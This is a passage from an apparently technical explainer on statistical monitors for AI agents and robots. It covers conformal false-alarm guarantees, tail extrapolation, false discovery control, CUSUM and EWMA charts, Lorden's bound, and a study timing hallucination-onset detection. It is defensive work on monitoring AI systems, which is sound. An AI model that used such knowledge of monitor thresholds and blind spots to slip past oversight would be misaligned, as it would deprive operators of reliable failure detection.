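If the new episode is healthy too, all $n+1$ scores are exchangeable. Then, barring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to last, and $p$ is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$. A monitor that raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$ therefore has a false-alarm rate of

$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

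where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. The argument uses nothing about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the monitor. A bad monitor gets the same false-alarm rate as a good one and simply misses more failures.

With 100 healthy episodes and a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, the condition $p \le 0.05$ allows at most four healthy scores at or above the new one, so the threshold is the 96th smallest healthy score. This gives a false-alarm rate of 5/101, or 4.95%. The more obvious choice, the 95th smallest, would exceed the limit, with a rate of 6/101, or 5.9%.

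This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. Suppose the episodes are independent and the scores continuous. For each calibration score, let $U_i$ be the chance that a new healthy episode scores higher. The $U_i$ are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the fifth-highest score, so the realised false-alarm rate is the fifth smallest of the 100 $U_i$, which has a Beta(5, 96) distribution. In general, the distribution is Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) with $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$.

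The false-alarm rate follows Beta(5, 96), which has a mean of 4.95%, a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and a central 95% range of 1.6% to 9.9%. About one operator in eleven would have a rate above 8% without knowing it. With 1,000 healthy episodes, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.7 points. Lower targets need more data because, with $n$ healthy episodes and a target rate of $\alpha$, the standard deviation divided by the target is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration points and a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5%.

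An operator who wants assurance about this particular threshold can raise it. With the 99th smallest score as the threshold, the realised false-alarm rate follows Beta(2, 99) and has a 3.7% chance of exceeding 5%. The average rate drops to 2%, but the monitor misses more failures. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, for say 90% of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate stays at or below whatever level the operator later picks. In their example with 1,000 calibration points, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

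All of this requires new healthy episodes to be exchangeable with the old ones, and an update to the agent would break that condition. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to vet generated designs, notes that extensions exist for some kinds of change in the inputs.

### How many healthy episodes are enough

The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm budget of 5% requires at least 19 healthy episodes and a budget of 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, the conformal rule never raises an alarm, however extreme the score. The company with 10,000 episodes a day needed a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per episode for half of its alarms to be real. That requires at least 1,249 healthy episodes, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the highest healthy score. The realised false-alarm rate then has a standard deviation about as large as its mean.

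Checking a finished monitor takes even more data. Suppose it runs on $n$ fresh, independent healthy episodes and raises no alarm. If its true false-alarm rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 healthy episodes, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms a day for the company. Ruling out a rate above 0.08% takes 3,750 healthy episodes without a false alarm. The company processes that many episodes in nine hours, but someone still has to establish that they were healthy. A research team with only 100 recorded runs cannot rule out a rate above 0.08%.

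### Extrapolating the tail

When the target rate is too low for the data, an operator can fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it beyond them. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, take the curve from the theory that engineers use to choose the height of sea dikes. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a score $X$ exceeds a high initial threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

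$$\Pr(X - u > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale $\sigma$ stretches the curve and the shape $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls. A positive $\gamma$ means a heavy tail, zero an exponential one, and a negative $\gamma$ a tail with an upper end. If $N_u$ of $n$ calibration scores exceed $u$, the threshold for a false-alarm rate $q$ is

$$h \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left(\left(\frac{qn}{N_u}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right)$$

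Siffer and colleagues typically start from about 1,000 scores and set $u$ at their 98th percentile, which leaves 20 scores above $u$ for the fit. For a target of $q = 0.01\%$, the threshold $h$ lies far beyond these data, because only one score in 10,000 is expected to exceed it. As the stream continues, their algorithm treats any score above $h$ as an anomaly and excludes it from the fit. It adds scores between $u$ and $h$ to the fit and recomputes $h$.

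Twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the shape $\gamma$, with a standard error of about 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the threshold for 0.01% is $u + 2.6$ if $\gamma$ is 0 and $u + 4.7$ if $\gamma$ is 0.2. An operator who assumes $\gamma$ is 0 when it is 0.2 gets about five times as many false alarms as intended. Lowering $u$ brings in more scores, but some of them don't belong to the tail. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) notes that the formula is exact only in the limit where $u$ approaches the top of the distribution. For episode maxima, the method needs a large archive, because the top 2% of 100 maxima is only two numbers.

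The method also assumes that values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, though a variant subtracts a moving average first to cope with drift. In a test on network traffic, Siffer and colleagues tracked the share of packets that request a new connection, which jumps when an attacker scans for open ports. They calibrated on one day's traffic and ran the detector on the next day's with $q$ set to 0.01%. It caught 86% of the attack traffic with less than 4% false positives. These figures don't show whether the detector met its target false-alarm rate, because $q$ is a rate per 50-millisecond window, while the test counted every connection record inside a flagged window.

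### A threshold from recent errors

Hundman and colleagues couldn't calibrate thousands of spacecraft channels by hand, and their errors were not normal. They therefore let each channel's threshold follow from its recent smoothed errors. The candidates are thresholds $\mu + z\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of those errors and $z$ runs from about 2 to 10. For each candidate the program works out how much the mean and the standard deviation would fall if every error above it were removed, and it picks the candidate that maximises

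$$\frac{\Delta\mu/\mu + \Delta\sigma/\sigma}{A + B^2}$$

Here $A$ is the number of errors above the candidate threshold and $B$ is the number of separate stretches they form. Suppose a window holds 98 errors near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and two adjacent errors of 5. Removing the two large errors lowers the mean by 7% and the standard deviation by 66%. Dividing the sum of these reductions by $2 + 1^2$ gives 0.25. If the two errors were far apart, the divisor would be $2 + 2^2$ and the result would be half as large, so the rule favours thresholds that flag a few compact anomalies.

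Even a healthy window has a largest error, and the rule will often flag it. A second step therefore ranks the peak errors of the flagged stretches, together with the highest unflagged error, and checks for a clear drop from each error to the next. In an example from Hundman and colleagues, the peaks are 0.0140 and 0.0107, and the highest unflagged error is 0.0099. The drop is 23% from the first peak to the second, and 7% from the second peak to the highest unflagged error. With a minimum drop of 10%, the first stretch remains an anomaly and the second is reclassified as normal.

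None of this gives a false-alarm rate, because how often a healthy window contains a gap of 10% depends on the distribution of the errors, which the method is designed not to assume. The window may also contain the failure itself, which raises the threshold and can hide the failure. If a share $f$ of the window's errors sit at one raised level and the rest at a lower one, the raised errors exceed $\mu + 2\sigma$ only when $f$ is below one fifth, no matter how large they are.

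### Bands that vary over time

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most erratic moment of a healthy episode, which makes it too lenient everywhere else. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold change over the course of a task. Their method, FAIL-Detect, monitors robots that have learned from human demonstrations, and it needs only successful runs. It splits these into two groups. The first group supplies the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time and a measure of spread $v_t$. For each run $j$ in the second group the method finds the largest scaled deviation above the mean:

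$$M_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_t}{v_t}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $s_t > \mu_t + w v_t$, where $w$ is the 95% quantile of these maxima. This applies the rule for episode maxima to deviations from a moving mean. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole run.

Xu and colleagues compared nine ways of computing the score, and two did best in simulation. The first is the residual, or prediction error, of a network trained on successful runs to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. This error grows when the robot's observations and actions are unfamiliar. The second estimates how improbable the observations would be in a successful run.

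The simulated tasks included putting a nut on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to the other. For the main type of robot policy, each band's width was calculated from between 523 and 693 successful runs, and the tests used 1,000 or 2,000 runs. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation, and about 74% on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of healthy runs without an alarm. If the false-alarm rate had been the nominal 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a detection rate of 57%. Picking the best score for each setting after the tests also inflates these averages somewhat.

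Real robots produced far less calibration data. Xu and colleagues list calibration sizes for eight hardware bands, and five of these were calibrated on only 12 to 18 runs. Guaranteeing an average false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19. With 12 runs, even a band wide enough to cover the largest deviation among them has an average false-alarm rate of 1/13, or 7.7%.

Unfamiliar conditions caused more false alarms. When the towel started out crumpled next to a blue spatula, or was green instead of white or grey, bands set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run, because these runs were not exchangeable with the ones used to set the bands. In simulation, knocking the camera 10 cm upwards did not have this effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that the flagged successes were slow and jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be so, but false alarms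 are usually successes that resemble failures.

They also replaced the constant threshold of an earlier detector, STAC, with a band of this kind. Alarms came sooner in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task, which takes about 151 steps, the average alarm time fell from step 352 to step 119. Weighted accuracy rose in five settings and fell in three, so some of the early alarms were probably false. The gain is less certain for a language-model agent, because the band assumes that step 50 is the same stage of the task in every episode. The invoice agent may still be reading at step 50 in one month and already writing in another.

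### Thresholds that maximise F1

An operator with some labelled failures can try every threshold on a validation set and keep the one with the highest F1. Solomon and colleagues set the threshold of LumiMAS this way. In terms of the detection rate $D$, the false-alarm rate $F$ and the share of failures $\pi$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi D}{\pi(1 + D) + (1-\pi)F}$$

When $\pi$ is large, the factor $1-\pi$ gives false alarms little weight, so the best threshold is low. When $\pi$ is small, the same false-alarm rate counts for much more. Suppose healthy scores are normal with mean 0 and failure scores are normal with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Every row of this table uses the same monitor, and only the make-up of the validation set changes.

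| Failures in the validation set | Threshold with the highest F1 | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 20% | 88% |
| 10% | 1.69 | 4.6% | 62% |
| 1% | 2.47 | 0.7% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 3.12 | 0.09% | 13% |

If the company tuned its monitor on a balanced validation set and then deployed it where 0.1% of episodes fail, the monitor would detect 9 failures a day and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

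Nothing in the procedure limits the false-alarm rate. If a monitor's scores carry no information, $D$ and $F$ are equal at every threshold. If $x$ is their shared value, F1 is $2\pi x/(\pi + x)$, which is highest at $x = 1$. The threshold that maximizes F1 therefore flags everything, so the false-alarm rate is 100%, yet on a balanced set the F1 is 0.67, which looks respectable.

### Many tests at once

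The company wants a reasonable share of its alarms to be real, and a fixed cut-off on p-values can't ensure this. With a cut-off of 5%, about 500 of its 508 daily alarms were false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms (counted as zero when there are none), so controlling it amounts to setting a minimum for precision without any labelled failures.

The standard method for a batch of $m$ episodes is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms among flagged episodes, and flags the $k$ episodes with the smallest p-values. With 10,000 episodes and $\alpha$ = 50%, flagging 16 episodes requires the 16th smallest p-value to be at most $0.5 \times 16/10{,}000$, or 0.08%. The base-rate formula gave the same rate earlier,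 but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not require the number of failing episodes as an input.

Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because if the healthy scores in that set happen to be low, every new episode looks more anomalous. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over calibration sets. The dependence invalidates other procedures, such as Fisher's method, which pools many p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomaly. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, the false-alarm rate of Fisher's method is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

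The procedure also fails when the calibration set is small. With 100 healthy episodes in the set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and the company's monitor could flag episodes only if at least 199 of them had that p-value. On an average day, about 99 healthy episodes and at most 10 failures would have it, which is too few for the monitor to flag anything.

The batch procedure also has to wait for the end of the day. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, study rules that decide on each observation as it arrives. One of these, LORD, gives the test at time $t$ its own cut-off $\alpha_t$ and keeps

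$$\sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t \le \alpha \cdot \max(R(T), 1)$$

where $R(T)$ is the number of alarms so far. The sum on the left bounds the expected number of false alarms, and each new alarm allows the monitor to spend another $\alpha$. If failures are rare, long stretches pass without an alarm, the cut-offs shrink towards zero, and the monitor can no longer detect anything. Statisticians call this α-death.

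Rebjock and colleagues avoid it by giving older alarms less weight. Each alarm's weight is multiplied by $\delta$ at every step, and the cut-off never drops below $\alpha\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\eta$ is a constant added to the discounted number of alarms. With $\alpha = 10\%$, $\delta = 0.99$ and, for illustration, $\eta = 1$, the floor is 0.1%. At the company, this floor alone would give about 10 false alarms a day against at most 10 real ones, so at most about half of the alarms would be real, although the target was 90%. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average of the discounted ratio at a given moment. Long quiet periods, when the ratio is close to zero, lower that average, but the low average does not apply to an operator who has just received an alarm. In their simulations, too, precision fell as anomalies became rarer.

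The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given everything before it, and dependence in the data can violate this condition. To handle dependence over the last $L$ steps, Rebjock and colleagues wait $L$ steps before letting an alarm raise later cut-offs. On a public set of server measurements, where 4.16% of time stamps were anomalous, neither LORD nor its fading version kept the ordinary false discovery rate close to its target, though both did better on the discounted rate. The p-values came from a crude forecast that assumed normal data. In simulations, a fixed cut-off gave about the same trade-off between precision and recall as the fading rules. The advantage of the fading rules is that the operator can choose a target precision before seeing any labels.

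## Control charts that add up small deviations

A threshold on single scores misses a failure whose steps are each only slightly odd. Token entropy, for example, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Suppose the invoice agent's token entropy stays about one standard deviation above forecast for the rest of the episode after the file server returns the empty folder at step 83. One healthy step in six is at least that far above forecast, so no sensible threshold would flag any of these steps alone, but a healthy episode would rarely have forty of them in a row.

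Factories have the same problem when a machine wears slowly. They use control charts, which plot a statistic and signal when it leaves its limits. Some charts plot only the latest measurement, while others combine it with earlier ones.

### Three charts on one stream of residuals

Let $r_t$ be a residual standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on healthy steps. The Shewhart chart, which dates from the 1920s, signals when $r_t$ is above 3 or below −3, regardless of earlier residuals. A monitor that compares each step with a fixed threshold is a Shewhart chart.

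The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average in which old residuals fade:

$$E_t = \lambda r_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a residual from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as the newest one. Averaging reduces noise, so on healthy steps the standard deviation of $E_t$ soon settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, or 0.23, and the limits can be much tighter. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course (Bourazas, 2026), multiplies this standard deviation by 2.701 to get one false alarm in 370 steps on average, which puts the limits at ±0.62.

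The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up deviations instead of averaging them. It keeps one sum for upward changes and another for downward ones:

$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + r_t - k), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - r_t - k)$$

Both sums start at zero, and the chart signals when either exceeds a limit $h$. A plain sum of healthy residuals would wander further from zero the longer it ran. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step pulls the sum back down, so only a shift larger than $k$ can keep it rising. Resetting negative sums to zero discards old evidence of health. Without the reset, eighty good steps would build up a large negative sum, which the failure would have to cancel before the chart could signal.

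The table shows the three charts applied to invented entropy residuals, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The EWMA and the CUSUM start at zero before step 81.

| Step | Residual (limit 3) | EWMA (limit 0.62) | Upward CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 82 | −0.6 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 83 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 84 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 85 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| 86 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
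| 87 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 3.4 |
| 88 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| 89 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 4.1 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 1.3 | 0.68 | 5.5 |

No residual reaches even 2, so the Shewhart chart does not signal. The other two charts signal at step 91. The CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the problem began, which is the step after its last zero (here, step 83).

These charts work on signed residuals. An anomaly score such as the root mean square is never negative and is around 1 on healthy steps, so a monitor that accumulates it has to subtract its mean on those steps first, and needs only the upward sum. Such scores are also skewed, so the figures below, which assume normal residuals, would not hold for them.

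### Run length and delay

Let $T$ be the step of the first alarm. The average run length, ARL0, is the mean of $T$ when nothing ever changes. For independent normal residuals, the chance that a healthy step lands outside the Shewhart limits is 0.27%, so

$$\text{ARL}_0 = \frac{1}{0.0027} \approx 370$$

Run lengths of a Shewhart chart follow a geometric distribution, so their standard deviation is about as large as their mean. Half of all healthy runs end in a false alarm within 256 steps, and about 28% of healthy 120-step episodes would contain at least one.

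If a change begins at step $\nu$, the delay is $T - \nu$, and the mean delay is averaged over runs with no alarm before $\nu$. For a chart with memory, this mean depends on the value of the statistic when the change begins. Published tables usually give the average run length of a chart that starts at zero with the change already present. For a CUSUM this is the least favourable start, because a sum already above zero is closer to the threshold. The run length also counts the first changed step, so the failure in the table has a run length of 9 and a delay of 8.

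When the mean shifts up by one standard deviation, a residual exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%, and the Shewhart chart takes about 44 steps to signal. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a technical post by a maker of statistics software, compares it with a two-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average run length, Shewhart | Average run length, CUSUM |
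|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARL0) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a one-standard-deviation shift four times as fast. It loses this advantage on large shifts, because a single residual of 4 adds only 3.5 to a sum that must exceed 5 before the chart signals. Bourazas shows that the Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with $k = 3$ and $h = 0$, which makes it ideal for a shift of six standard deviations. Many engineers run both charts, but then either one can produce a false alarm, and the combined ARL0 could be as low as about 206.

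The EWMA and the CUSUM perform about equally well. With ARL0 at 200 and each chart tuned to the size of the shift, Bourazas lists average run lengths of 7.7 steps for the EWMA and 7.4 for the CUSUM when the shift is one standard deviation, and 19.7 and 19.3 when it is half that size. An EWMA with a small $\lambda$ has the practical advantage that its ARL0 stays closer to the nominal value when the residuals are not normal, because it averages many of them.

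### Where the CUSUM figures come from

The successive values of a CUSUM depend on one another, so its ARL0 is not simply one over a probability. Software computes it numerically, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas reproduces, is accurate enough for most purposes. For the upward sum alone,

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

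The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps and overshoots its boundaries. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $b$ is 6.166 and

$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{6.166} - 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 938$$

The downward sum has the same $\text{ARL}_0$ as the upward sum, 938. Their false-alarm rates add, so the two-sided chart has $1/\text{ARL}_0 = 1/938 + 1/938$, which gives an $\text{ARL}_0$ of 469. The exact value is 465.

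The same formula gives the delay. If residuals shift up by $\delta$, each increment of the upward sum averages $\delta - k$ instead of $-k$, which is what would happen on healthy data with an allowance of $k - \delta$. For $\delta = 1$, the formula with −0.5 in place of $k$ gives

$$\text{ARL}_1 \approx \frac{e^{-6.166} + 6.166 - 1}{0.5} \approx 10.3$$

The downward sum almost never signals during an upward shift and changes nothing.

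The run length grows exponentially with $h$ on healthy data but only linearly after a shift, so a CUSUM can meet a strict false-alarm limit with little added delay. To keep false alarms to 1% of healthy 120-step episodes, the operator needs an ARL0 of about 12,000. A CUSUM reaches this with $h = 8.2$, which raises its run length for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 steps to 17. A Shewhart chart needs limits at 3.93, which raise its run length for the same shift from 44 steps to about 600. In the invoice episode, where 38 steps remain from the onset, the CUSUM would usually catch the failure, while the Shewhart chart would catch it about 6% of the time.

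The best allowance is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation. A chart with a smaller $k$ detects smaller shifts sooner and larger ones later. A CUSUM for the mean also reacts to increases in variance. In one of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation of the residuals without moving their mean cuts the average run length of an upward chart from 200 to 15. A healthy agent on an unusually varied task could therefore set off the alarm.

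### Lorden's bound

Could some cleverer rule detect the same shift in five steps, with no more false alarms? In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how far any rule can go. The answer depends on how much evidence each observation carries. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of healthy observations and $f_1$ the distribution after the change. The evidence in one observation $x$ is the log-likelihood ratio

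$$z = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio $z$ is positive when $x$ is more likely after the change than before. Its average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, measured in nats. For a normal residual whose mean shifts by $\delta$, $z = \delta(r - \delta/2)$ and $D = \delta^2/2$. The right allowance is therefore $k = \delta/2$, the value subtracted from $r$ in the formula for $z$.

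Lorden considered every alarm rule with an ARL0 of at least $\gamma$ and judged each by its worst average delay, over all possible onsets and all histories before the onset. As *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) summarises the result, the best achievable delay for large $\gamma$ is of the order

$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, explains how the proof that CUSUM attains this rate builds on one-sided tests. A new test starts at every step, adds up $z$ from that point, and signals when its sum reaches $\log\gamma$. On healthy data, the exponential of that sum, the likelihood ratio, has an expected value of 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches $\gamma$ is at most $1/\gamma$. Lorden proved that if each test's chance of a false alarm is bounded in this way, the first alarm from any of them comes after at least $\gamma$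 healthy steps on average.

Running all these tests at once is equivalent to running a CUSUM, because only the test with the largest sum matters at any moment, and resetting at zero drops a starting point as soon as a new one would give a larger sum. After the change, the test that began at the onset gains $D$ per step on average, so it reaches $\log\gamma$ after roughly $\log\gamma/D$ steps. By Lorden's lower bound, no rule can improve on that as $\gamma$ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every $\gamma$.

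*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes that measure as a "worst-worst-case" delay, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls it pessimistic, because it assumes that the observations just before the onset are the least helpful possible. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder version in 1985 that averages over those observations, and CUSUM attains the same leading rate under his version.

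However, $\log\gamma/D$ is only the leading term, and the remaining terms matter at realistic false-alarm rates. In the example above, the upward CUSUM has an ARL0 of 938 and $D = 0.5$, so the formula gives 13.7 steps, but the chart's actual run length is 10.3. This does not contradict the mathematical limit, because Siegmund's approximation gives a run length of about $2\log\text{ARL}_0 - 3.4$, and the constant becomes unimportant only when the logarithm is large.

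Optimality also requires independent observations and known $f_0$ and $f_1$, but fitting a monitor to healthy data alone does not provide $f_1$. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, give the corresponding bound when each distribution is known only to belong to some family. The denominator then contains the smallest divergence between the changed distribution and any healthy one. Suppose the mean residual of a healthy agent can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the task, and a failure moves it to 1. The nearest healthy mean is then 0.5 away instead of 1, so the divergence falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the delay is four times as long. Diversity in healthy behaviour therefore slows detection even when its range is known exactly.

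### Limits estimated from limited healthy data

So far we have assumed that the healthy mean and standard deviation are known exactly. In practice, an operator has to estimate both, and the estimation errors affect the chart for as long as it runs.

A mean estimated from 16 independent healthy steps is typically off by 0.25 standard deviations, and the chart then behaves on healthy data as it would after a real shift of that size. By JMP's figures, this error lowers the ARL0 of the CUSUM from 465 to 139, but that of the Shewhart chart only from 370 to 281. The CUSUM is affected more because it is designed to detect small, persistent deviations, and a wrong baseline produces one. With 100 independent steps, the typical error is 0.1 standard deviations, which still lowers the ARL0 of the CUSUM to about 350.

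Errors in the estimated standard deviation shift the limits of a Shewhart chart. With 50 independent steps, a typical error is 10% in either direction. If the limits are set at three estimated standard deviations, they actually fall at 2.7 standard deviations when the estimate is 10% too low and at 3.3 when it is 10% too high.

| Estimate of the standard deviation | True ARL0 | Healthy 120-step episodes with a false alarm |
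|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 144 | 57% |
| Exact | 370 | 28% |
| 10% too high | 1,034 | 11% |
| Average of the two wrong charts | 589 | 34% |

The two wrong charts have a longer average run length than the exact one, but also more early false alarms. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns of this pattern and distinguishes the ARL0 of one realised chart from the average over all the calibration sets that might have produced it.

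Counts that are mostly zero, such as tool errors per step, make this problem worse. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) studied a Shewhart chart for such data. In one setting, its ARL0 was 234 with known parameters. The average run length rose to 566, with a standard deviation of 1,117, when the parameters were estimated from 200 healthy observations. The paper concludes that matching the known-parameter chart could take more than 5,000 healthy observations, and it gives adjusted limits for smaller samples. These limits restore the average across charts, but not the ARL0 of any particular chart.

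*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) addresses the false-alarm rate of an individual chart. In its example, the target ARL0 was 100, and adjusting the threshold so that the average across charts met this target still left a substantial chance that an individual chart would give far more false alarms. Its bootstrap method treats the estimated baseline as if it were the truth, draws many artificial calibration sets from it, and measures how much the required threshold varies among these sets. The operator then adds enough margin to the threshold to reach the target with a chosen probability.

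In *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, Chatterjee and Qiu (2009) found that a CUSUM designed for normal data can have a true ARL0 far above or below the nominal one when the data are skewed, heavy-tailed or multimodal. They replace the single control limit with a series of limits, one for each number of steps since the sum was last zero. They set these limits by drawing artificial observations from a smoothed version of the healthy data and adjusting the limits until the simulated ARL0 matches the target. Because the draws are independent, the limits don't account for dependence between an agent's steps.

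For short episodes, an operator can apply the conformal rule to the CUSUM's highest value in each healthy calibration episode. This avoids assumptions about shape and dependence, and has the same requirements as for any other episode maximum.

### Detecting the onset of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), a June preprint by an independent researcher, applies this theory to hallucination, meaning text that a language model makes up. Itkin studies how many tokens pass between the first made-up token and the alarm.

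The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. The test set has 2,700 texts, of which 943 contain at least one hallucination and 1,757 contain none. It has about 341,000 tokens, of which 4.16% are hallucinated. For every token, Itkin computed 33 features, including text statistics, the probability the generating model assigned to it, and a score for whether the source supports the text.

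The main detector is a recurrent network, a GRU, that reads the features in order and outputs a probability $\hat{p}_t$ that token $t$ is hallucinated. It learned this from the human labels, so it is a supervised classifier and not a residual-based monitor. Itkin reads it as a CUSUM whose increment comes from training. A classifier trained in the usual way learns to estimate the log-odds, $\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$. For a classifier that looks at one token at a time, these equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that reflects how common hallucination is. With the constant removed, they can serve as the increment:

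$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{\hat{p}_t}{1-\hat{p}_t} - k\right)$$

Here $k$ is midway between the average log-odds on faithful tokens and the average on hallucinated ones. The equivalence is less exact for a recurrent network, because $\hat{p}_t$ already reflects earlier tokens and the sum counts their evidence again. The network's log-odds on consecutive tokens had a correlation of 0.94.

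Itkin set each detector's threshold so that ARL0 was 100 on the clean texts joined end to end. An alarm at or after the onset counted as a detection, while an earlier alarm or no alarm counted as a miss.

| Detector | Average delay among caught onsets, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
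| Recurrent network, threshold on its probability | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A CUSUM built on normal distributions for the 33 features took about 41 tokens to detect an onset, because those distributions fit the features badly. Itkin writes in the summary that every detector caught fewer than a third of onsets, but the nonlinear classifier caught 40%. Counting each missed onset as a delay of all the tokens left in the text raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

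Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from replacing it with the nonlinear one, not from adding up evidence. That change cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens. Running a CUSUM on the nonlinear classifier's scores cut another 4.5, and switching to the recurrent network cut a further 1.9, which is within the noise. This breakdown is uncertain because the detectors caught different onsets, and a detector that catches only the easiest 24% will look faster than one that catches 40%.

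Itkin concludes that detection is hard when false alarms must be rare, but an ARL0 of 100 tokens still allows frequent false alarms. The average text has 126 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, 72% of clean texts would contain at least one. Itkin notes that a 1% rate per text would need a rate per token near 0.01%, but reports no results at that level. False alarms also cause some of the misses. When Itkin tightened the threshold of the recurrent CUSUM to raise its ARL0 from 50 to 100 and then 200 tokens, the share of onsets it caught rose from 19% to 24% and then 32%, presumably because fewer false alarms came before the onset.

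For comparison, suppose an alarm ignores the text and goes off at each token with a chance of 1 in 100. By a rough calculation, in a text of 126 tokens with the onset equally likely to be anywhere, its first alarm comes at or after the onset about 28% of the time, with an average delay of 37 tokens. The linear classifier did only slightly better. The recurrent network caught no more onsets than the random alarm would, but it caught them much sooner.

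### The 1.3-token floor

Itkin sets these delays against Lorden's bound. Treating the features as independent and normal, the study estimates that hallucinated tokens diverge from faithful ones by about 3.5 nats per token, which gives

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}$$

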